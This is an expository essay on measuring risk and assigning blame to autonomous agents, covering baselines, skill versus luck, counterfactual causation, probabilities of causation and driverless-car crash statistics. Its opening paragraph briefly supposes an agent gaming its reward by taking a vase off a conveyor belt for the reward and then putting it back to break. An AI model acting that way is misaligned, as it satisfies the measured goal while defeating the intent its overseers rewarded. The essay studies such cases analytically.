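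The recommended approach is to start the comparison at the beginning, but this also has a drawback. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks may collect the reward and then put the vase back, so that it breaks as it would have without the agent.

If the agent doesn't do the job, someone else may, so the comparison is incomplete until we specify who or what replaces the agent. If a courier would have taken the parcel by road, the risk without the robot is 4%, and the robot's excess risk from taking the bridge is 6 percentage points instead of 10. If the courier would have raced across the bridge with a 15% chance of an accident, the robot's excess risk is −5 points.

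### Comparing with the same random draw

Chance also complicates the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room where a person comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere with the person in those cases, and should leave the vase intact in the other 90%.

Comparing averages would miss some failures. Suppose the agent stops the person every time, but breaks the vase itself in one-ninth of the other cases. The vase still breaks 10% of the time, the same as if the agent had done nothing, even though the agent has interfered in 10% of cases and caused damage in another 10%.

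To detect this, we have to compare the outcomes with and without the agent *in the same random draw*, so that the person is on the way in both runs or in neither. With separate draws, an agent that does nothing would appear to break the vase in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases and to save it in another 9%.

Comparing flight simulator runs with and without a collision avoidance system also separates induced near collisions, which the system causes, from unresolved ones, which it fails to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to apply their refinement outside simulations. Carpenter similarly says that once aircraft carry the system, it will probably be involved in any real collision, and it will be hard to tell whether it caused the collision or failed to prevent it.

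Two planes collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS. The collision is hard to classify as induced or unresolved because the answer depends on how both crews would have flown without the system.

### When absence is too easy a standard

An agent can look good in this comparison because the outcome without it is terrible. Suppose the delivery robot's parcel contains urgent medicine, and leaving it at the depot gives the patient a 20% chance of serious harm. If an accident on the way is equally bad and a safe arrival prevents the harm, taking the bridge cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. The robot then has an excess risk of −10 percentage points relative to its absence, even though it took the worst route and the tunnel would have cut the risk to 2%.

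Looking only at induced risk makes the problem worse. A collision alarm that never gives advice is useless, but it induces no risk. Its risk ratio is 1, so a rule against causing harm would accept it.

Unresolved risk includes such failures, as supporters of the position can point out, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have done more. Katz and colleagues show a simplified version of the ACAS X table in which the best action just before some collisions is to give no advice, because neither climbing nor descending would help. A collision from that point counts as unresolved, even though no advice given at that moment could have prevented it.

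TCAS II shows the opposite case. In Stroeve's encounters with turns, it prevented 99.8% of the near collisions and left 208 per 100,000 unresolved. ACAS Xa left about 5, with the same sensor information and the same pilot responses. So although TCAS II removed nearly all the danger, at least 203 of the 208 were excess relative to a policy that engineers could build.

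## Explaining a single failure by actions and chance

A risk ratio summarizes thousands of encounters, but the investigators of the Überlingen collision had to explain just one. Courts and insurers usually have to do the same, with a record of what the agent did and an injured person who wants to know why the accident happened.

People who favor judging each case separately argue that accountability concerns what happened, not an average. The delivery robot has an excess risk of 8 percentage points every time it takes the bridge instead of the tunnel, but 900 in a thousand bridge trips end safely, and nobody claims compensation for those. Some of the other 100 trips might have ended in an accident in the tunnel too, and it seems unfair to blame the choice of route for them.

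*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) makes the same distinction between general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and claims about a particular event, such as "the faulty brakes caused this accident, not the rain". Excess risk supports only general claims.

Judging an agent by outcomes can be misleading, because two robots can make the same choice on the same day and only the unlucky one has an accident. An account of a single failure therefore has to separate the effect of the agent's actions from the effect of chance.

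### Skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf use simple algebra to separate the effects of an agent's actions from those of chance. They aim to train agents faster, but the algebra also applies to failures. A failure counts as 1 and a safe finish as 0. For a policy π, let V(s) be the probability of failure from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π.

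At each step, the probability of failure changes twice. When the agent picks an action, it goes from V(s) to Q(s, a). When chance picks the next state s′, it goes from Q(s, a) to V(s′). Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as an imaginary second agent called "nature", whose actions are the choices of next state. The two changes are

- **skill:** A = Q(s, a) − V(s)
- **luck:** B = V(s′) − Q(s, a)

Adding up all the changes in a run cancels every intermediate value and leaves

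outcome = V(starting state) + sum of the A terms + sum of the B terms.

Positive terms here contribute to failure. The original version is about rewards, so its positive terms are good, and it gives less weight to later steps.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the tunnel on 90% of its trips and the bridge on the other 10%. Its average failure probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028. One day it takes the bridge and has an accident. The policy's average accounts for 0.028, the choice of the bridge for 0.10 − 0.028 = 0.072, and bad luck for 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

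A robot that always takes the bridge has an average of 0.10, so its accident splits into 0.10 for the average, 0 for the action and 0.90 for chance. No fault is attributed to its action, even though the usually careful robot gets 0.072 for the same action.

For any policy, the skill terms in each state average zero over the actions the policy takes there, because the baseline is the policy itself. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, its skill term there is exactly zero, however reckless the action. This suits training, where the goal is to find actions that work better than the agent's usual ones. It is a serious flaw for accountability, because the baseline for a consistently reckless agent already includes its recklessness.

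### Measuring each choice against the lowest achievable risk

The cancellation works for any run, whichever policy produced it, so V and Q can come from a different policy. If they come from the best achievable policy, V(s) becomes m(s), the lowest achievable failure probability from state s. Q(s, a) becomes m(s, a), the lowest achievable once the agent has taken action a. The same addition gives

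outcome = m(starting state) + sum of [m(s, a) − m(s)] + sum of [m(s′) − m(s, a)].

The first term is the unavoidable risk. The terms for the agent's choices are never negative, since no action can lower the risk below the lowest achievable. The luck terms can have either sign and average zero. For a robot that has to deliver and takes the bridge, the result is

- **accident:** 0.02 unavoidable + 0.08 from choosing the bridge + 0.90 bad luck = 1
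- **safe arrival:** 0.02 unavoidable + 0.08 from choosing the bridge − 0.10 good luck = 0

Taking the bridge now counts the same 0.08 against the robot whether or not it usually takes the bridge, and whether or not it arrives. Because luck averages to zero, the choice terms average over many runs to the policy's excess risk relative to the best policy.

With one decision, this tells us nothing about the choice that the excess risk did not. In longer runs, it also shows when the agent went wrong. Suppose the bridge is icy on a fifth of trips. A robot that slows to a crawl on ice fails 30% of the time, which is the best it can do, and a robot that finds no ice fails 5% of the time. The bridge's overall risk is still 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 10%. A robot that keeps its speed on ice fails 50% of the time. If it meets ice, keeps its speed and has an accident, the account looks like this:

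| Event | Lowest achievable risk afterwards | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the depot | 2% | – | Unavoidable |
| Takes the bridge | 10% | +8 points | Choice |
| Meets ice | 30% | +20 points | Luck |
| Keeps its speed | 50% | +20 points | Choice |
| Has an accident | 100% | +50 points | Luck |

Choices account for 28 points, and most of those come from the robot's speed rather than its route.

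The agent may not see the whole state. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend their decomposition to such agents by replacing the state with the history of the agent's observations and actions. The same change works with minimum risks. Suppose the robot at the two doors, with the microphone and the slippery floor, hears the hazard on the left but goes left anyway. Given what it heard, going right would fail 28% of the time and going left 82%. If it has an accident, the failure breaks down into 0.28 minimum risk + 0.54 from the choice + 0.18 bad luck = 1. When the noise comes from the right, going left is the better choice, so the choice term is zero. The noise comes from each side half the time, so the choice term averages 27 percentage points, which is the robot's excess risk relative to the best policy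 with the same observations.

The 0.90 attributed to bad luck in the bridge accident is the difference between the accident, counted as 1, and the 10% risk that the robot accepted. It does not measure whether the accident would have happened on another route. An injured person may still find the attribution odd, because the robot would very probably have been safe in the tunnel.

### Replacing actions in the same run

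*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) compares the actual outcome with what would have happened under other actions. The method replays a run with some of the agent's actions replaced by choices from a baseline policy. If the replay reaches the same state and takes the same action as the original run, it reuses the original result; otherwise, it samples chance events again. The difference between the actual and replayed outcomes is the joint effect of the replaced actions, and the Shapley value divides this effect among those actions.

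The delivery robot has only one action to replace. Suppose it has an accident on the bridge and the baseline policy would have taken the tunnel. The actual outcome is 1 and the replayed outcome averages 0.02, so the choice of the bridge is assigned 0.98 of the accident. After a safe crossing, the choice is assigned 0 − 0.02 = −0.02, a small credit for avoiding an accident that the tunnel might have produced. Over many trips, the average is 0.1 × 0.98 − 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.08. This equals the excess risk found by the earlier method, but this method assigns blame only to trips that end in an accident.

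The baseline policy matters here too:

| Baseline policy | Blame for choosing the bridge, given an accident |
|---|---|
| The robot's own (always the bridge) | 0 |
| A route picked at random | 0.65 |
| Road (careful operator) | 0.96 |
| Tunnel (best delivery route) | 0.98 |

Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline in training, so the consistently reckless robot again escapes blame. But they also allow other baselines, and show how the choice affects credit in a small grid world where an agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline agent acts at random, all 13 steps get similar credit. The steps after the door get almost none if the baseline agent can already find its way but cannot use keys or doors, because it would have taken those steps anyway.

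Li and colleagues also built a test of whether a method can tell skill from luck. An agent's first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides. A random agent averages 0.5 on either branch, so Pan and Schölkopf's skill term for the first action is zero on both. Li and colleagues think the first action deserves more credit after a success on the skill branch. Of the methods they compared, only theirs gave the first action more credit on the skill branch and gave none to the last action on the luck branch.

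With a random baseline, the last action gets a share of 0.375 and the first gets 0.125 after a success on the skill branch. On the luck branch, the last action gets zero, while the first gets +0.25 if the coin lands well and −0.25 if it lands badly. Those two values average zero, but a single run produces only one of them. The method therefore separates skill from luck on average, but the coin toss still affects the first action's share in any single run.

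The robot's 0.98 also depends on the assumption that the accident on the bridge carries no information about conditions in the tunnel. When the replay sends the robot through the tunnel, it draws a new random outcome, independent of the accident. Li and colleagues correctly say that any decision process can be written with independent noise of this kind, but the same process can also be written in other ways that give different answers about the tunnel.

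### Inferring the noise

A structural causal model makes such assumptions explicit. Suppose weather causes every accident, so that the bridge fails on the worst 10% of days and the tunnel on the worst 2%. An accident on the bridge then shows that the day was among the worst 10%. The tunnel would have failed on a fifth of those days, so the robot would have been safe there with probability 80%. If the routes had independent noise instead, the accident would give no information about the tunnel, and the probability would be 98%.

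*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends a treatment at each round, and a clinician can accept or override it. In one run, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment eventually failed. The researchers inferred the noise from that run and estimated what would have happened if the patient had instead received vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) at step 10. They found that treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. This estimate uses 100 samples of the noise, so it could easily be off by a few percentage points.

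They then ask how the change would have helped. Different drugs at step 10 alter the patient's condition, but they also alter what the AI and the clinician do later. To separate these two effects, they keep the ventilation at step 10 but change all later treatments to those the AI and clinician would have chosen after vasopressors. Treatment then succeeds with probability 0.374. The patient loses the remaining 0.446 when the vasopressors have no direct effect on the body.

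| How the change at step 10 affects the outcome | Effect | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through later decisions | 0.374 | 45.6% |
| Through the patient's state | 0.446 | 54.4% |
| Total | 0.82 | 100% |

The second figure generally can't be calculated directly by changing the drug and freezing all later treatments, because that gives a different number and the two parts no longer add up to the total. A grid-world experiment in the same paper shows this.

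The whole 0.82 follows from one decision at step 10, and the split only describes the paths by which that decision would have affected the outcome, so the 54.4% is not the environment's share of the fault. The split can still affect blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses might bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision rather than all of it. The split can also guide an investigation. Here, knowing what the patient's state would have been at step 13 would remove nearly all the uncertainty about the part of the effect that passes through the patient's state.

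A single failure can have many such turning points. In 600 simulated failures, the researchers found 8,728 alternative actions, an average of about 15 per failure, that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Finding an action that would probably have saved the patient therefore does not identify a single cause of the failure.

### When two causes are each sufficient

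The opposite problem arises when no single change would have prevented the failure. Suppose the robot takes an icy corner on the bridge too fast, and either the speed or the ice alone would have sent it over the edge. Under the "but for" test, neither was a cause, because the other would have been enough. The manufacturer can therefore blame the ice, while the city can blame the speed.

Halpern's version of this case is a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match. With the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he developed a definition of *actual causation* that fixes the test by applying it under a contingency, which is a change to some other part of the situation. If either the ice or the speed is taken away, the accident depends on the other, so the original definition counts both as causes. Further conditions keep the definition from counting everything as a cause.

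*Responsibility and blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines an action's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. The icy corner needs one change, so the speed and the ice each have a degree of 1/2. In an election won 6–5, each winning voter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others have to switch before one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least roughly, with how people assign responsibility.

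These degrees do not have to add up to 1. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and if the accident had needed both speed and ice, each would have a degree of 1, for a total of 2. The degrees therefore cannot be used to divide a failure probability between a policy and its environment.

Halpern's 2015 revision has a stricter rule for contingencies, which lets an investigator freeze parts of the situation as they actually were but not change them. In the icy corner example, this makes speed and ice together the cause, and each only part of it. The stricter rule is useful when one cause takes effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the "but for" test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and remove Suzy's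 throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not, because nothing we could freeze would make the outcome depend on it. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, a 2026 paper, builds on this revised definition to explain outcomes under uncertainty. A related idea in legal theory is Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Halpern compares it with his own approach in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014).

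Freezing facts can go wrong when agents respond to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison, but would not have done so otherwise. If we freeze the poison and remove the antidote, the person dies, so the revised definition makes the antidote a cause of survival, even though the person would have survived without it. In the same way, an investigator who freezes another driver's swerve may forget that the driver swerved only because the robot braked.

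Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose a definition that accounts for the information on which each agent acted. In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, accounting for this information and correcting a related problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to calculate responsibility.

Even with these definitions, a baseline is still necessary. If the robot takes the tunnel, the safest delivery route, and has an accident there on a day when the bridge was clear, its choice has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the accident would not have happened if it had taken the bridge. A robot that has an accident on the bridge when the tunnel was clear gets the same score. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude the agent's intentions and available alternatives from their definitions, and acknowledge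 that moral judgments need both. Their separate measure of blame accounts for the agent's beliefs, but someone still has to decide whether the risk was reasonable to take.

### How far the data can settle the answer

A log of past trips cannot decide between 80% and 98% for the tunnel, but the failure rates do limit the possible answers.

Let x be the percentage of days on which both routes would fail. The two failure rates then fix every other entry in this table:

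| | Tunnel would fail | Tunnel would be safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge would fail | x | 10 − x | 10 |
| Bridge would be safe | 2 − x | 88 + x | 90 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

No entry can be negative, so x is between 0 and 2. Given an accident on the bridge, the chance that the tunnel would have been safe is (10 − x)/10, which ranges from 80% to 100%.

- If x = 2, the tunnel fails only on days when the bridge would too, and the answer is 80%. Fully shared noise has this effect.
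- If the causes are independent, x = 10% of 2, or 0.2, and the answer is 98%.
- If x = 0, the routes never fail on the same day, and the answer is 100%. This could happen if accidents come from crowding and people who crowd one route leave the other empty.

Tian and Pearl (2013) call this chance the *probability of necessity* in *Probabilities of Causation* and prove that such bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions. When conditions do not influence which route the agent takes, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, where the relative risk, RR, is the failure rate of the action divided by that of the alternative. For the bridge and the tunnel, RR is 5, so the bound is 80%.

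Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before finding that an exposure caused someone's illness. This rule is cautious. By the formula, a relative risk above 2 guarantees that the probability of necessity exceeds 50%, meaning the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm, but the probability can also exceed 50% at lower relative risks. The robot on the bridge passes this test easily, and the dispute over causal models does not change the result. A robot that had an accident on the road would narrowly fail, since the road's 4% risk is exactly twice the tunnel's 2%, even though the chance that the tunnel would have prevented its accident could be anything from 50% to 100%.

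Researchers often avoid ranges by assuming one particular model. A common choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to identify the patients for whom a new treatment policy would have made the most difference. Each possible outcome gets a score based on its probability plus random noise, and the outcome with the highest score happens. The noise stays the same when the action changes. With only two outcomes, this amounts to fully shared noise, so the model gives 80% for the robot. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues also needed an assumption about the noise to get a single figure for their sepsis case. They say that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest using bounds instead.

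The bounds can be too wide to help. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example in which a transition normally happens 60% of the time, but its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. The Gumbel-max model gives 65%. Lally and colleagues object that this makes the resulting state more likely than usual, even though it was possible in the original case and did not occur. They add a *monotonicity* assumption, under which observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and not observing a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. Together with a second assumption that the Gumbel-max model already satisfies, this narrows the range to exactly 60%.

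For the robot, monotonicity means that when there is an accident on the bridge, the tunnel's risk is at least its usual 2%. This narrows the range to 80–98%. The assumption is sensible if weather causes the accidents and wrong if crowding does, so using it requires some knowledge of how the accidents happen.

The failure rates may also be uncertain. If trials show only that the bridge fails 8% to 12% of the time and the tunnel 1% to 3%, the lower bound falls from 80% to 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%. A more recent method by Lally and colleagues allows for both problems in longer tasks. It looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a good enough expected result under every model that fits the data. An investigator therefore doesn't need to settle which model is right before saying that a change would have helped.

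Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range, including a record of conditions on the day. Suppose a fifth of days are windy, and the bridge fails on 42% of those but on only 2% of calm days, while the tunnel fails 2% of the time in any weather. The overall rates are still 10% and 2%. If the accident happened on a windy day, the probability that the tunnel would have been safe is at least 1 − 2/42, or 95%. If it happened on a calm day, that probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the investigator knows less than the overall rates seemed to imply. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from measured conditions such as wind. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from incomplete knowledge of which factors affect which.

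Comparing free choices with a randomized trial can reveal more. Tian and Pearl give an invented example in which the family of a man who died after taking a drug sues its maker. In a randomized trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, which suggests that the drug rarely matters. When people choose for themselves, half take the drug. Of those who take it, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who don't, so the drug seems to protect people.

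Together, the figures prove the family's case. The trial shows that 14 in every 1,000 people would die without the drug. Non-users make up half the population, and 28 in 1,000 of them die, which is 14 in 1,000 of the whole population. Everyone who would die without the drug is therefore a non-user, so the users who died would all have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%. The trial alone sets no limits on this probability for people who choose for themselves. The formula 1 − 1/RR does not hold here, because the people who would have died anyway avoided the drug. Applied to the trial's figures, it would give only 12.5%. An operator could make the same comparison for its robots by assigning routes at random on some days and letting the robots choose on others.

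The most direct evidence is what happened on the other route at the time of the accident. If a second robot went through the tunnel at that moment and arrived safely, the tunnel would probably have been safe for the first robot too. Simulating both routes with the same random numbers gives less direct evidence, because the simulator's programmers decided which random numbers the routes share. The result is only as reliable as their knowledge of what causes the accidents.

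## Judging total harm without separating its causes

Even with a good record of an accident, an investigator may still have a wide range of answers about what would have happened on another route. Some people conclude that it is not worth trying to separate the risk caused by the policy from the risk built into the environment. They would judge an autonomous system by the total harm that comes from using it, whatever the causes. For the robot that takes the bridge, that is about 100 accidents in a thousand trips.

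Supporters of judging total harm focus on the people who get hurt. A pedestrian with a broken leg is no better off because 2 of the robot's 10 percentage points of risk were unavoidable. Separating avoidable from unavoidable risk may affect who pays the hospital bill, but it doesn't change how many people are injured.

They also distrust the split because the developer can often influence the baseline, for example by leaving the tunnel out of the model. There are 100 accidents whether or not the model includes the tunnel, and counting them doesn't require a structural causal model, a list of permitted policies or a simulated driver.

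Judging total harm also requires a baseline, because a count alone doesn't show whether 100 accidents is too many. The usual baseline is the harm people cause when they do the same job, which researchers can look up in public records instead of calculating.

### Positive risk balance

For driverless cars, this standard is called *positive risk balance*, meaning that the cars should cause no more harm than human drivers do. It goes back to *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the Ethics Commission for Germany's transport minister. Under the report's second rule, licensing is unjustified unless it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). Under the third, risks that technology cannot remove are acceptable as long as the balance is positive,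 so nobody has to measure those risks separately.

iMOVE, an Australian transport research center, makes the point more strongly in its summary of the report, saying that introducing automated cars is an ethical imperative if they have fewer accidents than human drivers. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, write that the German car industry in particular has since made positive risk balance its main guide to acceptable safety.

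### Driverless fleets and human drivers

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those of all human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
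|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row is based on about 182 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's count, the reduction is between about 79% and 85%. The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, so its range is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

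Deaths alone are too rare to compare. Koopman and Widen give the US average as about one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, there would be fewer than four deaths over Waymo's whole mileage. Waymo still relies partly on simulations to assess deaths, such as the reconstructed crashes in Chandler.

Waymo does this analysis itself. It uses the method of *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. Teoh and colleagues, whose institute is funded by auto insurers, did an outside check covering about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. They estimated that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%).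 For crashes with injuries, the rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%), very close to Waymo's own figure.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports their finding that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Both differences were statistically significant. But these were liability claims, which people make when they hold the insured driver or car responsible. The figures therefore already sort harm by fault to some extent, which makes them weaker support for judging total harm without separating its causes.

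Little of this applies to other companies. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the others publish little or nothing about their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files federal crash reports. Its results agree in direction with those of Kusano and colleagues, who found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. But the mix of crash types cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often overall.

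### Adjusting for reporting, roads and time

All of these studies go beyond comparing crashes per mile with a national average. The first difficulty is that, for most of the period, driverless fleets had to report any contact that caused damage, while people leave many crashes unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Teoh and colleagues instead adjusted the driverless crash count, reading 736 reports and dropping the 577 that a reasonable person would not have taken to the police. The airbag comparison uses neither correction and still shows a reduction of 82%, which is good evidence that reporting does not explain the result.

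A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which makes 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

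Roads make a bigger difference. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Koopman and Widen cite a fivefold difference in death rates between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.

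Teoh and colleagues also left out freeways but did not weight by neighborhood. Their human injury rate for San Francisco is 1.27, less than a fifth of Waymo's figure of 6.71 for human drivers. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each study draws the city's boundary and weights the streets inside it. The reduction in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's figures and 76% by Teoh and colleagues'. Across all cities, the two studies agree on the reduction, but their rates for both Waymo and human drivers differ about 2.5-fold, so some of that agreement may be luck.

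The comparison still does not adjust for time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by hour, nobody can tell whether Waymo's cars drive more at night, which would make the comparison unfair to them, or drive worse at night, which would not.

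All this undercuts the claim that counting crashes avoids the need to separate risk by cause. A crowded street in San Francisco raises any driver's crash rate, and the analysts don't want to attribute that increase to Waymo. So they estimate how often people would have crashed in the same places, which is a counterfactual about averages rather than a single crash. Supporters of counting crashes can fairly reply that public records are enough for this rough adjustment, whereas identifying the best achievable policy requires a full model of the environment.

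### Two fleets on different roads

An invented example shows what can happen without the adjustment. Two fleets each drive 100 million miles.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on quiet roads | 90 million | 20 million |
| Crashes on quiet roads | 180 (2 per million miles) | 20 (1 per million miles) |
| Miles on busy streets | 10 million | 80 million |
| Crashes on busy streets | 100 (10 per million miles) | 640 (8 per million miles) |
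| All crashes | 280 (2.8 per million miles) | 660 (6.6 per million miles) |

Fleet A's overall crash rate is less than half of B's, yet B has the lower rate on both kinds of road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. To remove it, they apply each fleet's rates to the same mix of roads. If each fleet drove half its miles on each kind of road, A would have 6 crashes per million miles and B would have 4.5. A city that chose A for its low overall rate and sent it onto busy streets would get 10 crashes per million miles, compared with 8 if it had chosen B.

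The adjustment is right only if the fleets did not choose their roads. Suppose both fleets' customers want the same trips, and A's software takes the quiet road whenever there is one. Then A's low total results from a good decision, and comparing the fleets road by road leaves out the effect of that decision.

With the delivery robot, the same adjustment hides a bad decision. An analyst who compares the robot only with people crossing the same bridge, and finds that they also fail 10% of the time, will report no excess risk. But the robot's one mistake was taking the bridge, and the adjustment counts the risk from that choice as part of the environment. Waymo's weighting could have the same effect on a small scale, because it is based on where the cars drove, including any detours the software chose. The effect is probably minor, since passengers decide where most trips begin and end.

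### What a low total can leave out

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average does not by itself make a fleet "safe", because the average reflects how people drive, not how well they could. Suppose 60% of human couriers race across the bridge, with a 15% chance of an accident, and the other 40% take the road, with a 4% chance. Their average risk is 10.6%. The robot's risk is 10%, so it has a positive risk balance, even though it is riskier than the couriers who take the road and could cut its risk to 2% by using the tunnel.

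Total harm can also be low even when one part of a system adds to it. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average vehicle, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The computer driver makes the same car more dangerous, but not by enough to cancel the benefit of the braking. They call this a *risk subsidy*. Detecting it requires comparing the same car with and without the computer driver, or at least comparing the fleet with people in similar cars. The claims study made the second comparison. Against drivers of recent models, Waymo's reductions were 86% and 90%, only two points lower than before. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

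Risk can also move from one group to another while the total falls. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but many people would still object. Koopman and Widen report that *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), by experts who advised the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user should face more risk, even if the total goes down.

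By Waymo's figures, its cars pass that test so far:

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The last row shows that the 82% reduction is uneven across crash types. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's.

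Part of the drop in injuries comes from cars being empty rather than from how they drive. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car was occupied. Someone who cares only about total harm can welcome this, since an empty car has no occupants to hurt. But empty cars are probably not the main reason injuries are down, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's airbag rate is down by as much as its injury rate.

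A more important problem for this position is that a crash rate per mile doesn't measure total harm. Robotaxis may add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that this could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that its service would have to increase overall mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, but that is the wrong threshold because the effect depends on which trips the cars replace. When they replace human driving, they could cover 5.6 miles for every human mile (3.77 / 0.67) before injury crashes rose. When they replace a train journey, or a trip that nobody would otherwise have made, nearly every mile adds some risk. To work out the change in total harm, an analyst therefore has to know how people would have traveled without the cars, which is the same comparison with the agent's absence that this position was meant to avoid.

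### Whether statistical safety is enough

Koopman and Widen argue that positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. In one example, a driverless car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A person who did that would probably be liable for negligence, even if they had saved a thousand lives. A good record may affect the penalty, but courts decide guilt on the facts of the case. They want the same rule to apply to computer drivers, with the manufacturer held responsible.

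They don't want to replace totals with fault, however. If people rear-ended a fleet's robotaxis twice as often as other cars, the law might blame the driver behind every time, but the fleet would still be making the roads more dangerous. They therefore ask for both fewer at-fault crashes than human drivers have and fewer crashes of every kind.

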